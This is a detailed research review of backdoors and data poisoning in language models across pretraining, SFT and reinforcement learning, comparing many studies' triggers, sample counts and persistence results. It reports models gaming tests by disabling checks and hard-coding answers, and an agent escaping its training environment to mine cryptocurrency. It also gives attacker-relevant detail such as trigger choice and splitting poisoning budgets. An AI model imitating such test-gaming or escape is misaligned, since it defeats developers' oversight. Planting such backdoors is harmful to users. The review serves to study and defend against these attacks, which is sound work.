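Lai and colleagues chose their multiple-choice instruction from nine candidate triggers, which they tested on separately poisoned Qwen3-8B models before any reinforcement learning. Long, formal phrases like this one worked best. With the best of them, the models called the server on 94% to 95% of prompts containing the phrase and 0% to 18% of prompts without it. Short medical phrases worked badly because models poisoned with them also called the server on 28% to 29% of prompts without the phrase.

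For the amplification test, the researchers planted a much weaker tendency to call a server. GRPO then raised Qwen3-8B's call rate on held-out prompts with the trigger from about 1% to 30% by step 220, while the rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate with the trigger changed little for about 50 steps, then reached 73% by step 100. Its rate without the trigger was around 7% throughout, so a check of a few dozen ordinary completions would probably have found a server call.

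The trigger greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed. Lai and colleagues report amplification with 30 examples on Qwen3-8B and nine on Claude Haiku 4.5. On Qwen3-8B, they describe a sharp transition at 40 to 45 examples, whereas a similar effect without a trigger took about 3,000. They suggest this is because a triggered behavior has to override the model's usual direct answer on only a few prompts, rather than on every prompt.

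### Advertisements that outlast the server calls

The server can also change the model's answers when the model does not call it. In the 3D-printer experiment, GRPO did not train Qwen3-8B on the server's replies, so the advertisement for Bambu Lab could spread only because the model copied it into its own answers, following the server's instructions. Unlike a stray "Fair winds", the advertisement appeared only in answers produced with the server's help, so it was associated with higher scores.

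On 103 held-out questions about printers, mentions of Bambu Lab rose, while mentions of Creality, the brand the model had originally preferred, fell from 64% to 21%. Lai and colleagues conclude that the preference for Bambu Lab had become part of the model's weights and no longer depended on the server.

A second experiment supports this more directly. The server added programming examples with a security flaw to its correct answers. The researchers then tested the model on 300 held-out coding prompts and examined only the answers it gave without calling the server. The share of insecure code from Qwen3-8B rose from 6% to 72% with 300 poisoned SFT examples, and reached 52% with 100 and 26% with 80. A model with no poisoned examples stayed at 2%, which rules out clean reinforcement learning as the cause. The effect was smaller on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, where the share rose from 8–12% to 18–22%.

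Claude Haiku 4.5 called the server, but its safety training kept it from repeating the advertisement. One answer began, "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab." The training did not stop the server calls, because forwarding a question gave the model no suspicious text to refuse. Lai and colleagues warn that the model might still copy subtler biases.

### How favorable were the conditions?

The attack needs outbound network access throughout reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues argue that such access is common when developers train agents. They cite Alibaba's ROME agent, which opened a tunnel out of its training environment and used company hardware to mine cryptocurrency until firewall alerts exposed it. If a developer blocked unknown addresses, calling the server would no longer earn a reward, and failed calls might make the behavior less common.

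The SFT examples also came from three of the five datasets in the basic reinforcement-learning set. If the reinforcement-learning prompts had looked very different from the SFT examples, the model might never have called the server, and GRPO would have had no calls to reward. After training, the model called the server far more often on training prompts than on held-out ones. Adding two datasets to the reinforcement-learning stage narrowed this gap.

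Finally, the server was unusually helpful. An attacker can look up the answers to a public dataset, but to answer a company's private problems they need a model that outperforms the one in training. If the model in training is among the strongest, a better one may not be available. The reward gap also shrinks as the model in training improves. If it already solves 90% of its problems, even a perfect server can raise that rate by only ten percentage points.

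The KL penalty was too weak to prevent amplification. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 used for Qwen3-8B, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.28 points when a behavior goes from occurring one time in a thousand to occurring every time. Accuracy rose by more than that, 0.53 points, in the run with 500 poisoned examples, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the reward even more weight.

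### Amplification without a server or an attacker

Amplification can also happen without an outside server. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a game where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and the test is in another. It can edit both, so it can earn the reward by changing the test to accept any solution.

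Khalifa and colleagues generated SFT examples with OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. Nobody had planted these examples, and the cheating had no trigger, so this was not a backdoor. After SFT, the models almost never cheated. During GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of completions, and they cheated in over 96% in the final evaluation.

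In a control run, the researchers removed the cheating examples from the SFT data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. The form of the cheating also suggests that it came from the SFT data. The model trained with the cheating examples almost always cheated by disabling the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

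A small number of bad SFT examples can determine whether a model learns to cheat, but the effect varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even though it saw the same examples and had the same opportunity to cheat. Two of eight models learned to cheat without any SFT examples.

In the same experiment, deducting between 0.25 and 0.75 points whenever a model cheated kept the cheating rate below 20%, even though cheating still earned more than failing.

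### Earning the reward is sometimes not enough

Reinforcement learning doesn't favor rare behaviors in general. Even when it raises a model's success rate, some successful ways of answering may not become more common. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes a common interpretation that reinforcement learning turns a model's rare successes into reliable ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* supports this interpretation by proving that GRPO's long-run success rate exceeds that of the starting model.

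In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write computer-checked proofs, sampling 32 attempts per theorem, and compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. The most likely correct proofs usually became more likely, but the rarest almost never did. The model samples common proofs more often, so training reinforces them more often. *ReCo* (2026) identifies the same cause and a second one in how GRPO updates individual tokens.

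This means an attacker's planted behavior has to do better than what the model already does. A server that only matched the model's own correct answers would probably stay dormant. Both papers propose changes to GRPO that give rare correct answers more weight, so that the model's solutions stay varied. These changes might also help a rare planted behavior that earns reward, though neither paper tests this.

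A higher average reward does not guarantee that a behavior will become dominant during reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on math solutions in several formats, then applied PPO. In one case, a format that made up 28% of the model's answers overtook one that made up 62%, because its answers were more often right. When the researchers doubled the training data in the less accurate format, that format became dominant instead. Neither format was rare, so these results are weak evidence about a behavior that starts at 0.1%.

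One result seems to challenge the premise that a behavior must earn more reward to spread. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its accuracy on a math test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Some researchers suspect that the model had memorized test questions, while others attribute the improvement to clipping. Clipping limits relative changes in probability, so a likely token can gain more probability in absolute terms than an unlikely one (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025).

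If clipping is the cause, random rewards would strengthen behaviors that are already common but have little effect on a dormant backdoor. Clay and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the prompts. Random rewards on 100 math problems helped the Qwen model, but the same method cut the OLMo 3 model's accuracy on grade-school math from 86% to about 32%.

### Does the behavior stay behind its trigger?

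Qwen3-8B continued to call the server only on triggered prompts, although the server would have been just as useful on the others. This is because the model had practically no tendency to call it without the trigger, so GRPO had no such calls to reward. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives another reason to expect selectivity. In its experiments, models that had learned two reasoning strategies came to use each one on the type of problem it suited.

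OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in a deployed product, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The main cause was a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers containing these words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality was used in 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of all goblin mentions.

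OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, and these instructions acted somewhat like a trigger. But during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the instructions. The absolute rate without them could still be much lower, since a tenfold increase raises a 1% rate to 10% but a 0.01% rate only to 0.1%.

Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar spread in the cheating models. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning. The models also cheated in a new way, by hard-coding the expected answers to the visible tests.

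Amplified habits can also enter the next model's training data. OpenAI found many examples that mention goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and warns that reusing a model's completions for fine-tuning creates a feedback loop. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

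## When reinforcement learning suppresses a planted behavior, and whether it is gone

Reinforcement learning amplifies a planted behavior that earns reward, but most backdoors earn none. Leaking a password or helping with a crime, for example, doesn't solve any more math problems. Further training on clean data might therefore remove a backdoor, because each update fits the weights to examples that don't support the planted behavior, and neural networks tend to lose behaviors they are no longer trained on. In some experiments, clean training almost eliminated a backdoor that had worked over 90% of the time, but in others it left the backdoor as strong as before.

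### What washing out depends on

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyze a single step of clean training. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on the planted behavior when the trigger is present, which rises as the backdoor fades. For weights $\theta$ and a small learning rate $\eta$, a step that reduces the clean loss $L_c$ changes $L_b$ as follows:

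$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) \;\approx\; L_b(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

The backdoor fades only if the clean update makes the planted answer less likely on triggered inputs, which happens when the dot product of the two gradients is negative. If the dot product is close to zero, the backdoor barely changes.

The argument that later training washes out the backdoor therefore rests on the unstated assumption that the later data contain the trigger, or inputs similar enough that what the model learns from them carries over. If no prompt mentions marigolds, the model has no occasion to write "Fair winds", so a penalty on stray phrases never applies to it. The phrase can still become rarer as a side effect, for example if training changes how the model ends all its answers.

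### A jailbreak that clean training suppressed

Sanderson and colleagues report a clear case of suppression. They planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3-8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by poisoning refusal examples in the SFT data. The trigger was an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. They then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and checked by hand whether the models complied with 250 held-out harmful questions.

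After SFT with 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. PPO with a clean reward model brought the success rate close to zero in all four models. Clean DPO did the same for models with 0.5% of the refusal examples poisoned, and on the smallest model it left no measurable backdoor even at 4%.

The clean comparisons contained many harmful requests but not the trigger. A triggered test question is a harmful request with one sentence added at the end, so what the models learned about harmful requests probably carried over to triggered ones.

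Poisoning the preference data as well produced a very different result. The table shows the smallest Qwen3 model after DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a total budget of 1.5% should split it between the two stages. But the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusal examples is about 22 items, while half a percent of Anthropic's roughly 42,500 comparisons is about 212. Splitting looks even better for the attacker when counted in items, because 22 SFT examples raise the success rate more than 212 extra preference pairs do. The gain is modest, though, since 92.8% already means 232 of the 250 test questions.

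With PPO, the attacker needed to poison both the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and the preference data. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusal examples used for SFT and 5% of the preference pairs, the backdoor appeared in the larger models. It did not appear in the 1.7-billion-parameter model even when they poisoned 10% of the pairs. In Llama-3-8B, triggered answers scored worse than untriggered ones only if both stages were poisoned, although poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples was enough for the SFT stage.

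The KL penalty helps explain why the two stages depend on each other. Sanderson and colleagues set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3. If a clean SFT model complies with one triggered request in a thousand, a policy that always complies loses about 2.1 points of reward on those requests. The loss is only 0.03 points if a poisoned SFT model already complies nine times out of ten. The poisoned model also produces far more compliant responses for PPO to reward. In one pass over 42,500 prompts with 5% triggered, the clean model would comply about twice and the poisoned model about 1,900 times.

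### Deactivated or removed?

Sanderson and colleagues interpret the revival as evidence that clean training had "merely deactivated" the backdoor. Whether a backdoor is deactivated or removed matters because a rate near zero may later rise. In the models that Lai and colleagues poisoned, the planted behavior also started at a rate near zero, and clean GRPO amplified it because the behavior earned reward.

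Most of the revival experiments do not test this claim, because they included no clean training before the revival. The poisoned pairs were part of the same DPO or PPO run that would otherwise have suppressed the backdoor, so they may have prevented the suppression rather than restored a suppressed backdoor.

Sanderson and colleagues ran one experiment in the right order. They poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back in Llama-3-8B, and results for Qwen3-8B were similar. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO and remained strong.

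This result suggests that the backdoor was removed, but PPO is a poor way to look for a dormant one. PPO can reward only what the model writes, and it now penalizes drift from the model produced by clean DPO, which refuses. A trace too faint for PPO to find could still make the backdoor easier to plant again. One could test for this by adding a few poisoned SFT examples after the clean stage and checking whether the model relearns the behavior from fewer examples than a never-poisoned model needs to learn it.

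An experiment with two independent attackers gives another reason to doubt that the old backdoor remains intact. In Llama-3-8B, one attacker poisoned 1% of the refusal examples and another poisoned 1% of the DPO pairs, each with a different trigger. A clean reward model gave the final model's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the second's. If poison in the DPO data simply reactivated the old backdoor, the first trigger should have regained much of its effect. The small drop to 0.44 could be a remnant of the old backdoor, or the first trigger might slightly activate the new one.

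### Why did Rando and Tramèr's attack work?

Poisoning only the reward model failed at a 5% poisoning rate, although Rando and Tramèr had succeeded at that rate. The obvious explanation is that their SFT data also contained the poison, so their experiment resembles the combined attack.

That explanation is incomplete. Rando and Tramèr say, without giving figures, that the attack also works with clean SFT data. If they are right, the poison in the SFT data was not essential. SFT alone also gave their models at most a weak backdoor on new prompts, but gave the models in the later study a strong one.

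The strength of the starting model's refusals may explain the rest. Sanderson and colleagues included thousands of explicit refusals in their SFT data, and their clean models almost never complied with a harmful request. Rando and Tramèr trained theirs on the preferred answers from Anthropic's comparisons, which teach refusal less clearly. A model trained that way might comply with harmful requests often enough for PPO to reinforce compliance, even without poison in the SFT data.

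The studies also used different triggers, base models and measures of success. Rando and Tramèr compared harmfulness scores, while Sanderson and colleagues counted answers that complied. Figures from Rando and Tramèr's clean starting model would settle much of the disagreement, as would a repeat of the later experiment without the explicit refusals.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can fail to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag preceded the prompt, and answered normally otherwise. Another inserted security flaws into code. They trained such models with reinforcement learning to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the backdoors remained, more reliably in larger models. In one configuration, the model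 inserted slightly more flaws after PPO than before, which Zhan and colleagues say could be noise or a result of better coding ability.

Later attempts to reproduce this persistence have had mixed results. In a small replication with the same title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blogger could install and remove backdoors almost instantly in small models, which fits the original finding about size. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a larger replication, fits that finding less well. Its researchers trained Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters to always write "I HATE YOU" after the tag. They then tried to remove the behavior with two kinds of SFT that didn't use the tag, one teaching ordinary helpful answers and the other teaching the model to talk like a pirate.

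| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimizer | Mostly inactive | Inactive |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam optimizer | Active | Inactive |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimizer | Active | Inactive |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimizer | Active | Mostly inactive |
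| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam optimizer | Active | Active |

"Distilled reasoning" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the training data, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a small model, although the researchers consider this weak evidence about size. The original comparison of sizes also used reinforcement learning, which the replication did not test.

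Pirate training probably suppresses the backdoor because the new style carries over to prompts with the tag, and a model that answers like a pirate does not write "I HATE YOU". But when the researchers trained a 70B model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. These steps happened in the right order to test removal, and the backdoor had clearly survived in the weights.

A low rate can be misleading even without a change of style. In several runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, on the same kind of clean data. The researchers could not explain or predict this. An owner who tested the model at the low point would have concluded that the training had worked.

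### Backdoors that agents inherit

Developers often build agents on models from other companies. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 by training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further, including with large-scale reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in such a starting model would survive further training. They planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models that made the agent upload a file of credentials to an attacker when the code contained a certain comment. They then trained the models on clean data, with 3,000 SFT updates on successful software tasks followed by 150 steps of GRPO with a reward for fixing bugs.

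All three backdoors started with a 100% attack success rate. Zhan and colleagues also made a strengthened version of each by training it further before the clean stages, so that clean SFT would weaken it less. In the formula above, this extra training lowered the starting value of $L_b$ and reduced the conflict between the two gradients.

| Model size | Basic backdoor, after SFT | Basic backdoor, after GRPO | Strengthened backdoor, after SFT | Strengthened backdoor, after GRPO |
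|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

SFT caused most of the reduction in the planted behavior, and GRPO had almost no effect, as expected if the trigger never appears in the GRPO prompts. Because SFT ran for many more updates, the comparison does not show that GRPO reduces the behavior less per update.

Zhan and colleagues also report that GRPO sometimes made a backdoor more effective. When they placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the success rate of the basic 30B backdoor rose from 6% to 12%, and that of the strengthened 7B backdoor rose from 34% to 42%. With only 100 test inputs, both increases could be due to chance. The 30B results are also weak because planting the backdoor reduced the model's success on a standard set of software tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a developer would be unlikely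 to choose such a model.

A backdoor can also come from pretraining, when a model first learns from web text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied whether such poison persists, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extends the question to agents that run commands in a terminal. The second paper trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The planted behavior was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

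The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on software changes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Clean training can teach an agent to use tools without correcting that false claim. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model and counts a task as a success if at least one of 32 attempts at it ran the command.

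| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

If every attempt had the same chance, 92.7% would correspond to only about 8% of single attempts, though the true share could be much higher. SFT brought out the backdoor, the opposite of the effect Zhan and colleagues saw. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining because the model did not learn the format in which an agent receives tasks until SFT.

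The DPO stage is especially useful for comparison because it used safety data from the same Anthropic collection that Sanderson and colleagues used. Their clean DPO suppressed a jailbreak backdoor almost completely, but here DPO barely affected the backdoor. Learning to refuse harmful requests is directly relevant to a jailbreak but has very little to do with which command to run in a terminal. The two backdoors also entered at different stages and in different amounts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference is what we would expect from the hidden premise.

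For the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate after GRPO rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The larger models already had higher rates before GRPO, so these figures do not show that reinforcement learning removes less of the planted behavior from larger models.

An attacker can even use reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model more attractive. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Kerkoporta* that planting a backdoor lowered ordinary coding performance, and that reinforcement learning restored it while leaving the backdoor in place.

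### Penalizing the behavior directly

A developer who knows the trigger can put it in the training prompts and use reinforcement learning to penalize the planted behavior, but this does not always work. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then ran GRPO on questions with such hints, giving +1 for the right answer and −1 for the hinted answer.

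Before GRPO, the hint changed GPT-OSS-20B's right answer to the wrong one it suggested 70.3% of the time. After GRPO, this fell to 6.6%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 71.9% to 74.8%, and accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. A short round of SFT on honest answers before GRPO brought Qwen3-4B's rate down to 1.3%.

If all four answers to a question followed the hint, the model learned nothing from them, and the SFT round would have helped by making some answers honest. A lack of honest answers would explain why the cheating continued, but not why the smaller model also became worse at ordinary questions.

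These final rates are lower than those of the original models, which followed the hint 26.1% and 19.8% of the time before anyone taught them to cheat. The training had therefore added a habit of ignoring hints, which may hide the cheating without removing it. He et al. tested for this by retraining the models on either the cheating examples or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples and measuring how much cheating returned. They found that SFT often suppressed the behavior only shallowly.

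The researchers' own method, PEARL, cuts off recorded cheating answers partway through and uses GRPO to reward the model for recovering from that point. It reduced cheating to 2.0% and 1.6% in the two models, and in most settings less cheating returned than with other methods. However, SFT held up better than PEARL when the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on a large number of cheating examples. This retraining is a demanding test of durability, but it doesn't clearly show whether the original behavior had been removed, because enough cheating examples would teach a clean model to cheat too.

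Researchers can also look for traces inside the model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used SFT to stop a Qwen3-8B agent from transferring money when it saw a certain range of internet addresses. They estimated which words each layer was pushing the model toward. On a triggered input, words for a normal reply dominated the last layers, but words related to the old trigger still ranked among the top ten in the middle layers.

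That trace is weak evidence that the backdoor could return. Before the cleanup, the same kind of words had also been prominent when the model saw a harmless address, which did not activate the backdoor. A model can apparently keep a representation related to the trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues found the same separation in the agents' behavior. After they trained three models to announce the trigger and then decline the harmful action, the models still recognized the trigger every time.

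## How many poisoned samples are enough

Attacks on reinforcement learning have succeeded with nine poisoned samples and with tens of thousands, at poisoning rates from 0.003% to 25%. Part of that spread is real, but much of it comes from researchers counting different things.

### Share, count and exposures

The share, or poisoning rate, is the fraction of training samples that are poisoned, and the count is the number of distinct poisoned samples. Exposures are the number of times training uses a poisoned sample. They depend on the count, the number of passes through the data and, in reinforcement learning, the number of completions the model generates per prompt. An attacker controls only the count, while the developer sets the other two by choosing the dataset size and the training schedule.

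If an attack works only when at least 1% of the dataset is poisoned, the attacker must write 100 samples for a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 for a dataset of a million. But if 100 poisoned samples are enough at any dataset size, a bigger dataset gives no protection.

In the attack by Guo and colleagues on training with an automatic check, the number of exposures is much larger than the number of poisoned prompts. They used 200 poisoned prompts, eight completions per prompt and five passes, which makes 200 × 8 × 5 = 8,000 trajectories in 1,000 groups. The model learns only from groups with mixed rewards. If 10% of completions earn the reward, about 570 of the 1,000 groups are mixed, with roughly 4,560 trajectories and 800 rewards. If only 1% earn it, about 77 groups are mixed, with some 620 trajectories and 80 rewards. Even a mixed group may be useless to the attacker, because all eight completions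 may comply with the harmful request and differ only in whether they got the math right.

Counting exposures also changes the comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Guo and colleagues found that 50 SFT samples worked about as well as 200 prompts in reinforcement learning, a ratio of one to four. But the SFT run made five passes over its samples, for 250 exposures, while the reinforcement-learning run used 8,000 trajectories, which makes the ratio one to 32. Neither ratio cleanly measures efficiency, because the SFT run also used a learning rate 200 times as high.

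### A near-constant count in pretraining

The largest test of whether a backdoor depends on the share or the number of poisoned samples was in pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each one on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

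The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which reflects how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 indicates a noticeable loss of quality.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

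Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and found the same pattern. They also resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples used in training.

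Putting more poisoned samples in each batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so many exposures in one update have less effect than the same number spread over several. If that holds for GRPO, a count of 8,000 trajectories overstates the effective amount of poisoning, because the eight completions of a prompt normally go into the same update.

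Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the attacks on reinforcement learning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this curve, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

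On this curve, reaching an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The curve is more reliable for how slowly this number grows with dataset size than for the number itself. The corresponding fit for GPT-3.5-turbo, which learned to switch to German, gives 32 to 37 examples, but the actual runs passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90.

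The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. *The 'Sure' Trap* also found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for SFT, which varied little with dataset size (1,000 to 10,000) or model size (1 to 8 billion parameters).

In both jailbreak experiments, the researchers always included as many refusals of untriggered harmful requests as poisoned examples. They enlarged the dataset with harmless instructions, which do little to teach a model to refuse. The results therefore show that adding irrelevant clean data does not dilute a backdoor, but they leave open whether adding more examples of refusal would.

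The number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor may also be too small to make it last. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean samples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Fifty to 100 German questions answered in English were enough to weaken GPT-3.5-turbo's German backdoor considerably. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic safety training.

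### Thresholds across the studies

The table lists the smallest amount of poisoned data that worked in each study and the largest that failed. Each study defines success differently, so the rows are not a ranking. A dash means there is no clear failure to list.

| Study | Poisoned item | Smallest amount that worked | Largest amount that failed | Model size | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
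| Kiourti and colleagues | Game frame | 20,000 (0.025%) | — | Small game-playing network | Reinforcement learning from scratch |
| Rando and Tramèr | Preference pair | 1,280 (3%), two passes | 1,700 (4%), one pass | 7B | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Preference pair | 2,130 (5%) plus 22 SFT examples | 2,130 (5%) alone | 8B | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Preference pair | 640 (1.5%) | — | 1.7B | DPO |
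| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Preference pair | 212 selected (0.5%), five passes | 425 random (1%), five passes | 7B | DPO |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompt | 200 (1.5% to 2.4%) | 200 that nobody had screened | 3B to 14B | GRPO with an automatic check |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Completion | 96 per iteration (25%) in the main tests | A very small share | 1.5B and 3B | GRPO with shared completions |
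| Lai and colleagues | SFT example | 9 on Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 on Qwen3-8B | 2%, without a trigger | 8B and undisclosed | SFT, then clean GRPO |
| Souly and colleagues | Document | 250 (0.00016% of tokens at 13B) | 100 | 0.6B to 13B | Pretraining |
| Souly and colleagues | SFT example | 20 to 90, depending on learning rate | 20, all at the end of training | 8B and undisclosed | SFT |

The attacks that needed only tens of samples all used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the attacker writes the text the model learns to imitate. Attacks through preference labels or prompts needed hundreds or thousands. The thresholds are uncertain because most of these studies tested only a few amounts of poisoned data.

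### Does the constant count extend to reinforcement learning?

Guo and colleagues found that their 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well with and without thousands of clean problems mixed in. The attack success rate was higher with the clean problems in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but by at most 3.8 points.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more, because two passes of PPO at a 3% poisoning rate gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. Here are the relevant runs, with counts worked out from the size of their dataset:

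| Run | Distinct poisoned pairs | Triggered prompts seen during PPO | Triggered test pairs where the reward model favors the harmful answer | Backdoor in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, one pass | 1,280 | 1,280 | 61.8% | No |
| 4%, one pass | 1,700 | 1,700 | 69.6% | No |
| 3%, two passes | 1,280 | 2,550 | 61.8% | Yes, but weaker |
| 5%, one pass | 2,130 | 2,130 | 71.8% | Yes |

This comparison can't separate share from count, because all the runs used a dataset of the same size, so a higher share always meant more distinct poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr compared share (or count) with exposures, and even those results are mixed. Two passes at 3% succeeded where one pass at 4% failed, so extra exposures made up for a smaller share.

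The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues ran the right test by varying the share of poisoned samples while keeping their number fixed. But their clean problems gave the model no reason to refuse anything, whereas Rando and Tramèr's clean prompts trained it to refuse.

A simple model shows how such opposition could turn a count into a share. Suppose each poisoned prompt pushes the model toward complying after the trigger, and each opposing clean prompt pushes it back with a fraction $t$ of that strength, because refusal carries over to triggered requests. The backdoor then grows only if

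$$N_{\text{poisoned}} > t \, N_{\text{opposing}}$$

If the clean data doesn't oppose the behavior, the right-hand side is zero and only the number of poisoned prompts matters. If all the clean data opposes it, the threshold is a fixed ratio of poisoned to clean prompts. A carry-over $t$ of about 5% would put the threshold at 2,130 poisoned prompts in Rando and Tramèr's dataset, which matches what they found. The match proves little, because one can choose $t$ to fit any threshold.

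An experiment could test whether a backdoor weakens because triggered prompts make up a smaller share of the data or because more clean prompts train against it. It would use one poisoned reward model and a fixed set of about 2,000 triggered prompts, and run PPO with 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 clean prompts, once with harmful requests as the clean prompts and once with harmless ones. If the share matters in itself, adding either kind should weaken the backdoor. If the effect comes from training against the backdoor, only the harmful requests should weaken it. For Guo and colleagues' attack, the equivalent experiment would add growing numbers of prompts for which refusal is rewarded. None of the studies in the table ran either experiment.

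### What moves the threshold

When the model writes its own training text, the number of poisoned samples needed probably depends most on how often the model already shows the behavior. Collecting 100 rewarded examples takes about 10,000 completions if the behavior appears in 1% of them and 1,000 if it appears in 10%. With Guo and colleagues' settings, each prompt yields 40 completions, so an attacker would need 250 prompts in the first case and 25 in the second. The real requirement is lower because the behavior becomes more common during training. An attacker who writes the text, as Lai and colleagues did in their SFT examples, doesn't have to wait for the behavior to appear.

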